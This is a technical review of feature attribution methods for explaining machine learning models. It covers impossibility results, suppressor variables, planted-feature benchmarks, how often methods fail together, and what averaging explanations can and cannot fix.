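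An auditor who relies on these scores can therefore do no better than guessing. Suppose the auditor sees the 4 points and has to decide whether a small repayment would help. The auditor's rule receives the same number under $h$ and $k$, so it outputs "yes" with the same probability $p$ in both cases. It is right with probability $p$ under $h$ and $1-p$ under $k$, so its average accuracy across the two models is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. A rule that combines several methods does no better, because each method gives the same score under both models.

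This worst-case result doesn't show that attributions fail for every model or task. If the auditor knows the model is linear, 4 points for two years' income means 2 points per year, and repayment helps. Knowing that the risk score never falls as debt rises would also rule out $k$. An applicant who asks how many points the debt adds, compared with having no debt, gets the correct answer under both functions.

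Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely, then querying the model directly. Here the task is to check whether repaying a quarter of a year's income lowers the score, and one query at $d=1.75$ is enough. Vaguer tasks take more queries. If 5% of the changes an applicant could make would reverse the refusal, 60 random queries have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a model with many features, the useful changes may be much rarer, and the auditor also has to keep the queries realistic.

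The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It differs between the two functions: at $d=2$ it is 2 for $h$ and −4 for $k$. The −4 correctly indicates that a small repayment would backfire, but it doesn't show that paying off more than a year's income would help.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, measure how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They take all the functions in some class that make the same prediction as the model for the input, then keep those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation "informative" if the remaining set is less complex, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not decision trees in general, and gradients are uninformative about differentiable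 functions unless slopes and curvature are small.

They conclude that such explanations are meaningless to an auditor unless the developer guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. "Meaningless" seems too strong. An explanation can rule out the particular model an auditor was worried about and still leave an equally complex set of other models possible. But asking for a guarantee is sensible, because it can exclude functions like $k$.

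### A useful feature that says nothing about the target

People also tend to assume that a high-scoring feature carries information about the target, the quantity the model predicts. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $n$ be independent noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The model sees two features:

$$a = y + n, \qquad b = n, \qquad f = a - b = y.$$

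Feature $b$ alone predicts the label no better than chance. The sign of $a$ alone is right 69% of the time, and the two features together are always right, because subtracting $b$ removes the noise from $a$. Statisticians call a feature like $b$ a suppressor variable.

At $y=1$ and $n=2$, the features are $a=3$ and $b=2$.

| Method | Score for $a$ | Score for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
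| Gradient times input | 3 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 3 | −2 |
| Occlusion, zero baseline | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | 10 | 8 |
| Pattern (covariance with the model's output) | 1 | 0 |

In the data, a high $b$ is not a sign of $y=-1$, but a reader could easily take the −2 to mean that it is. Looking only at the top feature doesn't avoid the mistake. At $y=-1$ and $n=2$, the four methods that gave (3, −2) give 1 to $a$ and −2 to $b$, so they all rank $b$ first. This happens in about 40% of cases.

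Changing the baseline to the average input makes no difference, because both features average zero. Conditional Shapley values, which avoid unrealistic inputs, don't remove the problem either. Knowing that $a=3$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.64, and also knowing $b$ raises it to 1. Knowing $b$ alone doesn't change the expected output, so its score is half of the remaining 0.36, or 0.18, which has the opposite sign from before but still isn't zero.

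Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many methods do in a more general version of this example. Their two features contain noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only the first feature contains the label. The best classifier is linear, with weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

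The suppressor gets a nonzero weight whenever the noise is correlated, and that weight can be larger than the informative feature's. With $c=0.8$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, it is 2.4 times as large. The gradient, LIME, both versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and partial dependence plots all give the suppressor some importance. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, also change the suppressor.

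Five approaches give it exactly zero:

- Pattern scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output.
- M-plots show the model's average output among cases that share a value of the feature. For a suppressor, the plot is flat.
- FIRM measures how much that average varies.
- One kind of Shapley value divides up $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that the model explains.
- PatternAttribution applies the idea behind Pattern inside a neural network.

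These approaches all use the training data's correlations as well as the model. Wilming and colleagues also found that the Shapley result is zero if, as a shortcut, one trained model supplies the values for every subset of features, but not if each subset gets its own model. Giving zero here doesn't make a method sound in general, since PatternAttribution failed the tests by Sixt and colleagues.

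### Deciding what a correct score means

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that researchers work in the wrong order, designing an algorithm first and then looking for uses. The algorithm then ends up defining "importance", so nobody can say when its output is wrong. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers.

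Their example of a formal criterion is the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives feature $j$ a nonzero score only when $x_j$ and $y$ are statistically dependent. They argue that people already rely on this property when using attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, find new scientific relationships or choose what to change in the world. Most of the methods in the table lack it.

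Deletion tests don't detect the problem, because deleting $b$ makes the predictions worse and the test then rewards a method for crediting it.

But the model does use $b$. Its formula contains $b$, and without $b$ the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 69%. A method that scored $b$ at zero would hide this from a developer who wants to know which inputs the model needs. Even Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, grant that a feature's influence on the output may be useful for debugging.

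They are concerned with how people interpret that influence. In their medical example, the normal level of a blood marker differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex, or that the model is untrustworthy. Removing sex from the model would make its diagnoses worse. In this respect a suppressor differs from a shortcut, such as a watermark that happens to appear mostly on one class of image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature salience* that relying on an unstable shortcut can hurt a model on new data, whereas suppression often helps.

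Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "changing $b$". If the noise $n$ rises from 2 to 5, both features rise with it, to $a=6$ and $b=5$, and the output is still 1. If someone changes only the recorded value of $b$ from 2 to 5, the output falls to −2. Haufe and colleagues emphasise the first kind of change, and point out that the output of such a model is statistically independent of the suppressor. The second kind never happens in the training data, but the score of −2 is still a fair warning of what could happen if the instrument that measures $b$ fails, just as the interventional scores were for the lender's two databases.

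### Interactions and causes

Requiring each important feature to be associated with the target can exclude features that matter only in combination. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give the example of a target that is the product of two independent features. If each feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, each alone is independent of the product, although together they determine it. The statistical association property would force both features' scores to zero.

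To tell such an interaction from suppression, Martin and Haufe use causal knowledge. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes.

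Suppose the reading is 135. The probability of diabetes is 66% if the patient ate 60 grams of carbohydrate but 7% if the patient ate 80 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore tend to score a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. That is correct for interpreting this reading, but someone looking for causes might mistakenly conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

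Martin and Haufe's version, cc-Shapley, changes how the other features enter the calculation. For a set $S$ of other features, it measures

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)].$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means setting those features from outside instead of observing them. If someone set a patient's glucose to 135, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate for breakfast wouldn't change the estimate, and breakfast would score zero. In the product example, the two features cause the target, so setting one has the same effect as observing it, and both features keep their credit.

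The method requires a diagram of what causes what, which generally can't be derived from data alone. It also explains the relationship between the features and the disease, so an auditor can't use it to check whether a particular model has learned that relationship.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, take a different route and stay closer to the model. Their method, PatternLocal, extends Pattern to nonlinear models in three steps:

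1. Fit a linear model around the input, for example with LIME.
2. Apply it to real cases from the training data, giving more weight to those near the input. Call its outputs $\tilde y$.
3. Score each feature by how it varies with those outputs:

$$\phi_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}.$$

The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the result stable. PatternLocal uses the linear model's outputs instead of the true labels because the aim is to explain the model, including its mistakes.

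Gjølbye and colleagues tested the idea on a problem that combines an interaction with a suppressor. The label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, but the model's only inputs are $s_1+d$, $s_2-d$ and the noise $d$. LIME, Kernel SHAP and the gradient all gave $d$ substantial importance, while PatternLocal's score for it was almost zero. On image benchmarks with suppressors, PatternLocal also beat the other attribution methods in most settings.

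Their mathematical argument for an exact zero uses the features' covariances over the whole dataset, which is accurate only if the neighbourhood is very wide. In a narrow neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, and the formula returns LIME's own weights, apart from their scale. In the earlier example with $f=a-b$, if $y$ is instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the weighting is a bell curve as wide as the noise in $b$, then $b$ still scores half as much as $a$, with the opposite sign. An auditor would therefore have to report the neighbourhood's width along with the score.

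PatternLocal also needs enough training cases near the input, which may be unavailable if the data is private. Each feature must mean the same thing in every case, as it does in brain scans taken from a standard angle but not in ordinary photographs.

### Which question each score answers

For the suppressor example with $f=a-b$, an auditor might ask any of the following questions about $b$.

| Question | How to find out | Answer |
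|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if only the recorded value of $b$ changes? | Query the model | Yes, by one point per unit |
| Does the model need $b$ to predict well? | Train a model without it | Yes, accuracy falls from 100% to 69% |
| Does $b$ alone say anything about the label? | Test for an association in the data | No |
| Does the output change if the noise behind $b$ changes? | Use knowledge of what causes $a$ and $b$ | No, because the change cancels out |

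Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a zero baseline help with the first question, while Pattern helps with the third. When Integrated Gradients gives $b$ a score of −2 and Pattern gives it 0, neither is wrong, and there is no need to choose between the scores or average them. Agreement among the first four methods supports an answer only to the first question.

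The distinction matters most when the feature is a protected attribute. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to such an attribute either to exploit it or to remove its influence. Suppose $a$ is a test score that reflects a candidate's ability $y$ but also favours some backgrounds by an amount $n$, and $b$ records that amount. The model subtracts $b$, so its output doesn't depend on background. The standard methods would still all rate background as important, and a regulator might order the company to drop $b$. The company would then rank candidates by $a$ alone, which has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage that the model had been removing.

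## Tests on models with planted features

Anyone can work out the correct attribution for an invented model such as $f=a-b$. Experimenters can get a similar known answer for a trained network by planting a feature, such as a watermark, in its training data and making sure the network relies on it. Neely and colleagues found that researchers who judged methods by their agreement lacked such an answer.

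Whether methods fail together depends on individual cases, not averages. Suppose two methods each miss a planted watermark in 20 of 100 images. They might never miss it in the same image, or they might miss it in the same 20. If they err independently, they should both miss it in about 4. In general, two methods with error rates $p$ and $q$ have a joint error rate between

$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(p, q),$$

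and independence predicts $pq$. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), which asks vision-language models which of two inputs supported an answer, attaches the same warning to its own averages: they don't imply agreement on any particular item.

None of the six planted-feature and intervention studies below counts how often several methods fail on the same case. Five report average scores for each method, and the sixth tests only one attribution method. But the published numbers in three of the six provide some evidence about joint errors.

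### Networks that have to use a watermark

A network may not use a planted feature if other features also predict the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) prevented this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by randomly relabelling photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then altered every photograph with a positive label in one of five ways: a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise.

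A network that uses only the birds should now be right half the time. Its chance of reaching 95% on the 200 test photographs is below $10^{-43}$, so any network that reaches 95% must be using the alteration. If each label is instead kept with probability $r$, a network that uses only the birds has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$.

Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 passed 95%. For these, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the attribution that fell inside the region $R$ where the alteration could appear:

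$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

The share should be close to 100%. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP, and none of the five consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions covering 40% of the image, where an evenly spread map would score 40%. The share should also grow during training, as the network comes to rely on the alteration. The growth was clearest for SHAP with watermarks, while the other combinations showed weak or noisy trends.

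The networks could recognise a negative photograph only by the absence of the alteration, and the attribution maps often located a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one. Any method that only removes things from the image has the same limitation, so several methods may well fail on the same negative photographs. Zhou and colleagues averaged each method's scores separately, which doesn't show whether the failures overlapped, but their code is public, so somebody could rerun the experiment and count how often the methods fail on the same photographs.

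They also planted a feature in beer reviews, where only the choice between "a" and "the" predicted the label. A network was over 97% accurate on these reviews, but the two words received only 8.6% of its attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the text.

### Artefacts that the user doesn't know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal an artefact to someone who isn't looking for it. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added an artefact to one class: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. They then added the artefact to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the artefact's class, and clean if fewer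 than 10% did.

The table gives the average SSIM between each method's map and a map that marks only the artefact. The "clean" rows use images with the tag, so a high value there is a false alarm.

| Images, artefact and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag, reliant | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, tag, clean | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
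| Hands, blur, reliant | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Knees, tag, reliant | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, tag, clean | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Knees, blur, reliant | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Dogs, tag, reliant | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, tag, clean | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dogs, blur, reliant | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Agreement between methods was least informative on the dog photographs. All four methods highlighted the tag about as strongly on clean networks as on reliant ones, and the gradient highlighted it slightly more on the clean ones. An analyst could have learned almost nothing from four matching maps about whether the network used the tag. Guided Backpropagation had the highest scores for the tag in both kinds of network, which is consistent with its tendency to trace edges regardless of the weights.

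These averages allow a rough check of joint failure, with each combination of images and artefact as one case. A method counts as failing if its similarity on a reliant network is below 0.5, about where Adebayo and colleagues place the start of moderate similarity. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation each fail in three of the six cases, and SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients each fail in four. If the failures were independent, all four methods would fail together in 11% of cases. They fail together in 50%, the three cases with blur.

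Six cases are very few, and the blur scores are uncertain. An appendix table for the blurred hand X-rays gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 on what seems to be the same comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the scores of 0.13 to 0.21. With the appendix values, all four methods fail together in only two of the six cases (33%), which is still above the predicted 4%.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of reliant and clean networks on ordinary images, since a user who doesn't know about the tag might never look at an image that has one. They concluded that the maps wouldn't alert the user to the tag. But on hand X-rays, the similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except Guided Backpropagation. That is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. Perhaps nobody could tell what the difference meant. In a study with 200 participants,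 people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the reliant network a median rating of 3 out of 5, whether or not they had been warned about artefacts. Without any explanation, the median was 4.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a synthetic test, a heat map of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known artefact, close to the 1 scored by an ideal heat map. They proposed training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network it explains relies on an artefact. An accuracy of 0.5 then means the explanation contains no usable information.

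For each artefact, the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 clean networks on simple pictures of shapes, and kept 30 of each for testing. Using Integrated Gradients maps, the classifier distinguished reliant from clean networks with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.83 on one dataset and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other. The maps often contained no visible sign of the artefact.

This shows that the maps carry information, but not that the attributions are correct. Even an ideal heat map shouldn't reveal whether the network relies on the artefact when the image lacks it and comes from an unaffected class. The synthetic ideal map scored 0.49 on such images, as expected, but the real maps scored 0.59 to 0.69 on one dataset and at least 0.98 on the other, so the classifier must have picked up some other difference between the two groups of networks. The classifier also learned from labelled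 examples of the artefact, which an auditor looking for an unknown one wouldn't have. Because Cardozo and colleagues tested only one attribution method, their results can't show whether several would miss the same artefact.

### Objects that don't affect the output

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, focused on false alarms. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects lowered the first network's accuracy to chance and slightly raised the second's. A good method should therefore give the objects much more importance in the first network than in the second. Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast among the pixel-level methods.

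Their harshest test adds a dog to a scene and adjusts the dog's pixels until adding it barely changes the network's outputs. A method fails on an image if the average score of the area the dog covers changes by more than 10% when the dog is added. Only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did reasonably well. Most of the other methods, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, gave the dog much more importance than the part of the scene it covered on over 80% of the images.

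Error rates this high force some overlap. If several methods each fail on 80% of the same images, their joint failure rate must lie within these limits:

| Number of methods | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 51% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 80% |

The published rates can't show whether the methods share a cause of failure, because they are consistent with independent failures. But whether or not their failures are independent, two of the methods must fail together on at least 60% of images. If both always highlight an object that matters, their agreement multiplies the odds that the object matters by at most $1/0.6$, or about 1.7, and by only 1.25 if they fail on exactly the same images. Agreement between the two independent methods in the earlier probability model multiplied the odds by 16. Agreement can therefore be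 nearly worthless as evidence even without a shared assumption, because each method so often highlights objects that don't matter.

### Tetrominoes and edge detectors

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested sixteen methods on small grey images that contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. In two of the four tasks, the network has to tell a T from an L, each in a fixed position. In the third, the position and rotation of the shapes vary between images. In the fourth, both shapes appear in every image, and the label depends on whether they are both lighter or both darker than the background, or one is lighter and the other darker.

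The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a pixel beside the shape carries information about the noise under the shape. Such pixels are suppressors, and the benchmark counts any importance assigned to them as an error even though the network may use them.

Most methods did worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly all of them in the tasks with moving shapes and with both shapes. The moving shapes stood out strongly from the background, which helped the filter. So a map can closely match the answer key without containing any information about the model.

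Clark and colleagues describe the methods' performance as relatively homogeneous within most combinations of task and network. One would expect similar performance if the methods failed together, but similar averages don't establish that they did. Two methods that each put half their importance outside the shape may put that half on entirely different pixels. The sixteen methods were also not fully independent, since six used the same baseline of zeros. Different types of network led to different false alarms even when they solved the task about equally well.

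### Measured effects inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) provides the most direct comparison between agreement and correctness. Xie and Al-Moubayed examined features inside GPT-2 Small instead of words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and applied attribution methods to the probes.

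They then measured each feature's effect directly, by increasing its activation and recording how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. The results below are for a probe with one hidden layer and 116 features.

| Method | Rank correlation with size of effect | Rank correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
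| Gradient times input, average baseline | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more than any of them correlated with the measured effects. None of the correlations with direction was statistically significant.

For a linear probe, the three methods reduce to the same formula, so they agreed perfectly. Their shared scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the direction of the effects, compared with 0.41 for the probe's plain weights. An analyst who compared all four sets of scores and went with the majority would have chosen the worse answer.

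The formula suggests why. Averaged over sentences, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average activation over 2,000 test sentences and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference should be about zero, and its sign depends on which sentences happened to land in each sample. All three methods multiply a meaningful weight by the same accident of sampling. Scores for single sentences avoid this averaging, and they did track direction somewhat better.

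Xie and Al-Moubayed also planted changes in 100 pairs of sentences. They either deleted the only emotional word from a sentence or added a short clause to a neutral one, such as "it was" followed by an emotional word. Then they checked whether the methods ranked features that had changed above features that hadn't. The methods ranked 79% of these feature pairs correctly for additions and 51% for deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

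The paper reports one figure for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input because they are identical on a linear probe. This is the only result in this section that gives an exact joint error rate. All three methods misordered the same 21% of pairs after an addition and the same 49% after a deletion (ties count as half an error). If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about 1% of the time after an addition and 12% after a deletion.

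The attributions explain the probe, but the effects were measured in GPT-2's own output. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses, so a weak correlation may reflect a difference between the two models rather than a bad attribution. The study also covers only one small model, one layer and one task.

Other recent tests on language models lack a planted answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) calls the evaluation of attributions for open-ended text inherently ill-posed, because the model's internal computation provides no definite ground truth. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with five others on six models, using measures such as deletion. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 80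 comparisons in the main results. Those comparisons also use deletion, removing highly scored sentences and checking whether the original output becomes less likely. Deletion tests can rank methods, but they can't expose a failure caused by deletion itself.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these experiments assume that the model uses the planted feature as intended. Zhou and colleagues checked this for an earlier 2020 benchmark, in which dogs and birds each had their own type of background and the correct attribution was supposed to cover only the background. A network trained on those images was highly accurate when shown only the backgrounds, but also when shown only the animals, so a map that highlighted the dog could have been right.

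Yang and Kim's figures show a similar partial reliance. In one version of their data, dogs appeared in every picture of a bamboo forest and in no other scene. The network recognised 97% of the bamboo forests with a dog and 78% of those without one, so the dog was far from its only evidence.

The 85% threshold that Adebayo and colleagues set has the same gap. It shows that the tag is enough to change the prediction, but their answer key is correct only if nothing else in the image matters. Given a tagged X-ray of a child's hand, the network may respond to both the tag and the bones. Some of the false alarms on clean networks may also be partly correct. Those networks were trained without tags, so they may respond to one in arbitrary ways without changing the predicted class.

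Random labels solve most of this, but high accuracy guarantees only that the watermark decides the class. Suppose a watermark adds 10 points to a network's score and 1,000 other pixels each add or subtract 0.01 at random. The other pixels usually change the score by less than 1 point in total, so the network can still classify every image correctly. But the absolute values of their contributions sum to 10, so a perfectly accurate attribution puts only 50% of its total absolute attribution on the watermark. Yang and Kim's test has a related problem because it keeps only positive scores, so pixels of the dog whose contributions cancel out still count as important.

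AttributionLab avoids these doubts by setting the network's weights by hand, which is practical only for very simple tasks. For trained networks, mistakes in the answer key are especially misleading when counting the errors that methods share. Suppose two methods explain 100 images correctly, but the key is wrong for 10 of them. Both methods would be marked wrong on the same 10 images, whereas independent errors at that rate would overlap on only one image on average. The overlap would look like strong evidence of a shared failure.

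## Averaging explanations and training models for agreement

When attribution methods conflict, an analyst can combine their scores into one explanation. A developer can also train the model so that the methods conflict less. Either approach can reduce disagreement without correcting an error that all the methods share.

### What an average removes

Suppose a feature has a correct score, and $k$ methods each estimate it. All of them have the same bias $B$, meaning that each is off by $B$ on average. Each method's error also has variance $V$, and the errors of any two methods have correlation $r$. The expected squared error of their average is

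$$B^2 + V\left[r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right].$$

The formula is a special case of a 1996 result by Ueda and Nakano. *DICE* (2021), a paper on combining neural networks, gives the full result. The formula covers plain averages, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) points out that this kind of breakdown doesn't extend to nonlinear rules.

With $V=1$, $r=0.6$ and five methods, the variance term is $0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68$. Since $1/0.68$ is about 1.5, averaging the five methods reduces variance about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones. Even a thousand methods couldn't bring the variance term below 0.6. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias $B$, so if every method uses a baseline that hides a dark pixel, their average hides it too.

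*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) proved that averaging explanations reduces squared error by an amount equal to the disagreement between the methods. Suppose two methods score a feature 3 and 5, so each is a squared distance of 1 from their average of 4. If the correct score is 4, the methods have a mean squared error of 1 and their average has an error of 0. If the correct score is 10, the errors are 37 and 36. The reduction is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't measure how far the average is from the truth. When the methods agree exactly, averaging doesn't reduce the error, whether or not they are correct.

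The proof compares the average with a typical method, not the best one. If the correct score is 5, one of the two methods is exactly right, and the average is less accurate than that method alone.

Giving some methods more weight can help, but if no weight is negative, the combined score stays between the lowest and highest individual scores. If every method gives the applicant's two defaulted loans a score of zero, any weighted average of those scores is also zero.

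### Combinations tested by removing features

Rieger and Hansen averaged the maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. They then removed image segments, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how quickly the output of five ImageNet networks fell. The averaged map beat the best single method by 0.5 to 3.3 points on four networks and tied with Guided Backpropagation on the fifth.

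A test like this can miss a shared error because it compares the average only with similar methods. If all five maps overlook the same region, all their scores drop, and the average can still score highest. Rieger and Hansen did control for one kind of shared failure by including an edge detector. The average and its five components all scored higher than the detector, so they contained more than edges.

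Averaging also helped against manipulated images. Rieger and Hansen altered images slightly so that each image's explanation would resemble another image's. Alterations aimed at Guided Backpropagation had much less effect on LRP, and an average of three methods was harder to manipulate than any single method they tried. But they cite work by Heo and colleagues in which an attacker who could change the network's weights made every method considered give misleading explanations. An average therefore offers little protection against a developer who wants to mislead an auditor.

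In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) choose new weights for each prediction to minimise the explanation's infidelity, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, or the sum of the two. They fitted the weights on 50 altered inputs per image and tested them on 200 new ones. The table gives the infidelity when they optimised for infidelity alone, where lower is better.

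| Network | Best of seven single methods | Plain average | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The average with optimised weights beat the best single method on all five networks, though the plain average did worse than that method on every one. On ResNet18, the optimised average still beat the single methods when the test replaced pixels with zeros or the image's average instead of blurring them. But these are all removal tests, which have the problems with unfamiliar inputs described earlier.

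The level of infidelity can reveal a shared error that a comparison within the group would miss. In the saturated example, $\min(1, a+b)$ at $(1,1)$, suppose the test is equally likely to remove neither feature, only $a$, only $b$, or both. Occlusion and gradient times input give both features a score of zero, which fails to account for the drop when both are removed, so every weighting of these two methods has an infidelity of 0.25. Integrated Gradients, which scores each feature 0.5, has an infidelity of 0.125. An analyst who combined only the first two methods would need an outside method, or some idea of what a good infidelity value is, to notice the problem.

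Optimising for stability alone is riskier. A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable and could receive all the weight. In the experiments, Guided Backpropagation, which hardly responds to a network's last layers, was the most stable single method on three of the four convolutional networks. Decker and colleagues recommend optimising for infidelity as well. They acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the methods could carry over to the combination, and advise using a diverse set of methods.

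Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which explains a prediction with a rule. They score each explanation for complexity, stability and faithfulness, turn the scores into weights, and add up the weighted rankings. They judge the combined ranking by the same three measures, and mainly wanted it to avoid coming last on any of them. On one of the three credit datasets, however, it came last or tied for last on faithfulness under both main weighting schemes. That test used only ten cases, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

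Only the faithfulness measure depends on whether the right features rank highest. It replaces one feature at a time and checks whether the output changes most for the top-ranked ones, which is the same calculation as occlusion. A combination that ranks the two defaulted loans last therefore scores well.

### Combinations tested against the data

In *AGREE*, Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) combine the scores of several attribution methods, giving more weight to methods that agree better with the others. They tested the combined scores on eight public datasets by using them as feature weights in a second model, which predicts each case from its five nearest neighbours. AGREE matched or beat a plain average of rankings on seven of the eight datasets for explanations of single predictions, but brought no improvement for explanations of the whole model.

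This test measures whether high-scoring features help predict the outcome, but the explained network may not use those features. For example, a lender's network might ignore postcodes even though they predict defaults. If every method wrongly credits the postcode, the nearest-neighbour model may improve, which would make the shared error look like a success.

Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, generated six datasets in which the relevant features were known, because a formula with three or four features determined the outcome and the rest were noise. WISCA rescales each method's scores to between 0 and 1 and gives more weight to confident predictions. For a two-class model that assigns probability $p$ to one class, the weight is $1-4p(1-p)$, which is 0 at $p=0.5$ and 0.96 at $p=0.99$. WISCA ranked all the formula's features first in four of the six datasets,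 and its rankings were usually closest to those of the best single method.

If all the methods had credited noise, this test would have detected the error. But it scores explanations against the features in the formula, and a model may not use all of them. In one dataset, the formula multiplies one feature by 13, and the other three contribute far less. If all features lie between 0 and 1, as Banegas-Luna and colleagues state, a model could be about 93% accurate using that feature alone. A correct explanation of such a model would leave out the other three and get a lower score. The features were also generated separately, so the test couldn't reveal errors caused by correlated features or suppressors.

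On real data, Banegas-Luna and colleagues judged the explanations by whether they made sense. For two of the models that predicted bicycle rentals, the combined score for casual users was strongly negative, which they took to mean that fewer casual users lead to more rentals. However, the rental total in that dataset includes rentals by casual users.

### Why weighting by consensus favours related methods

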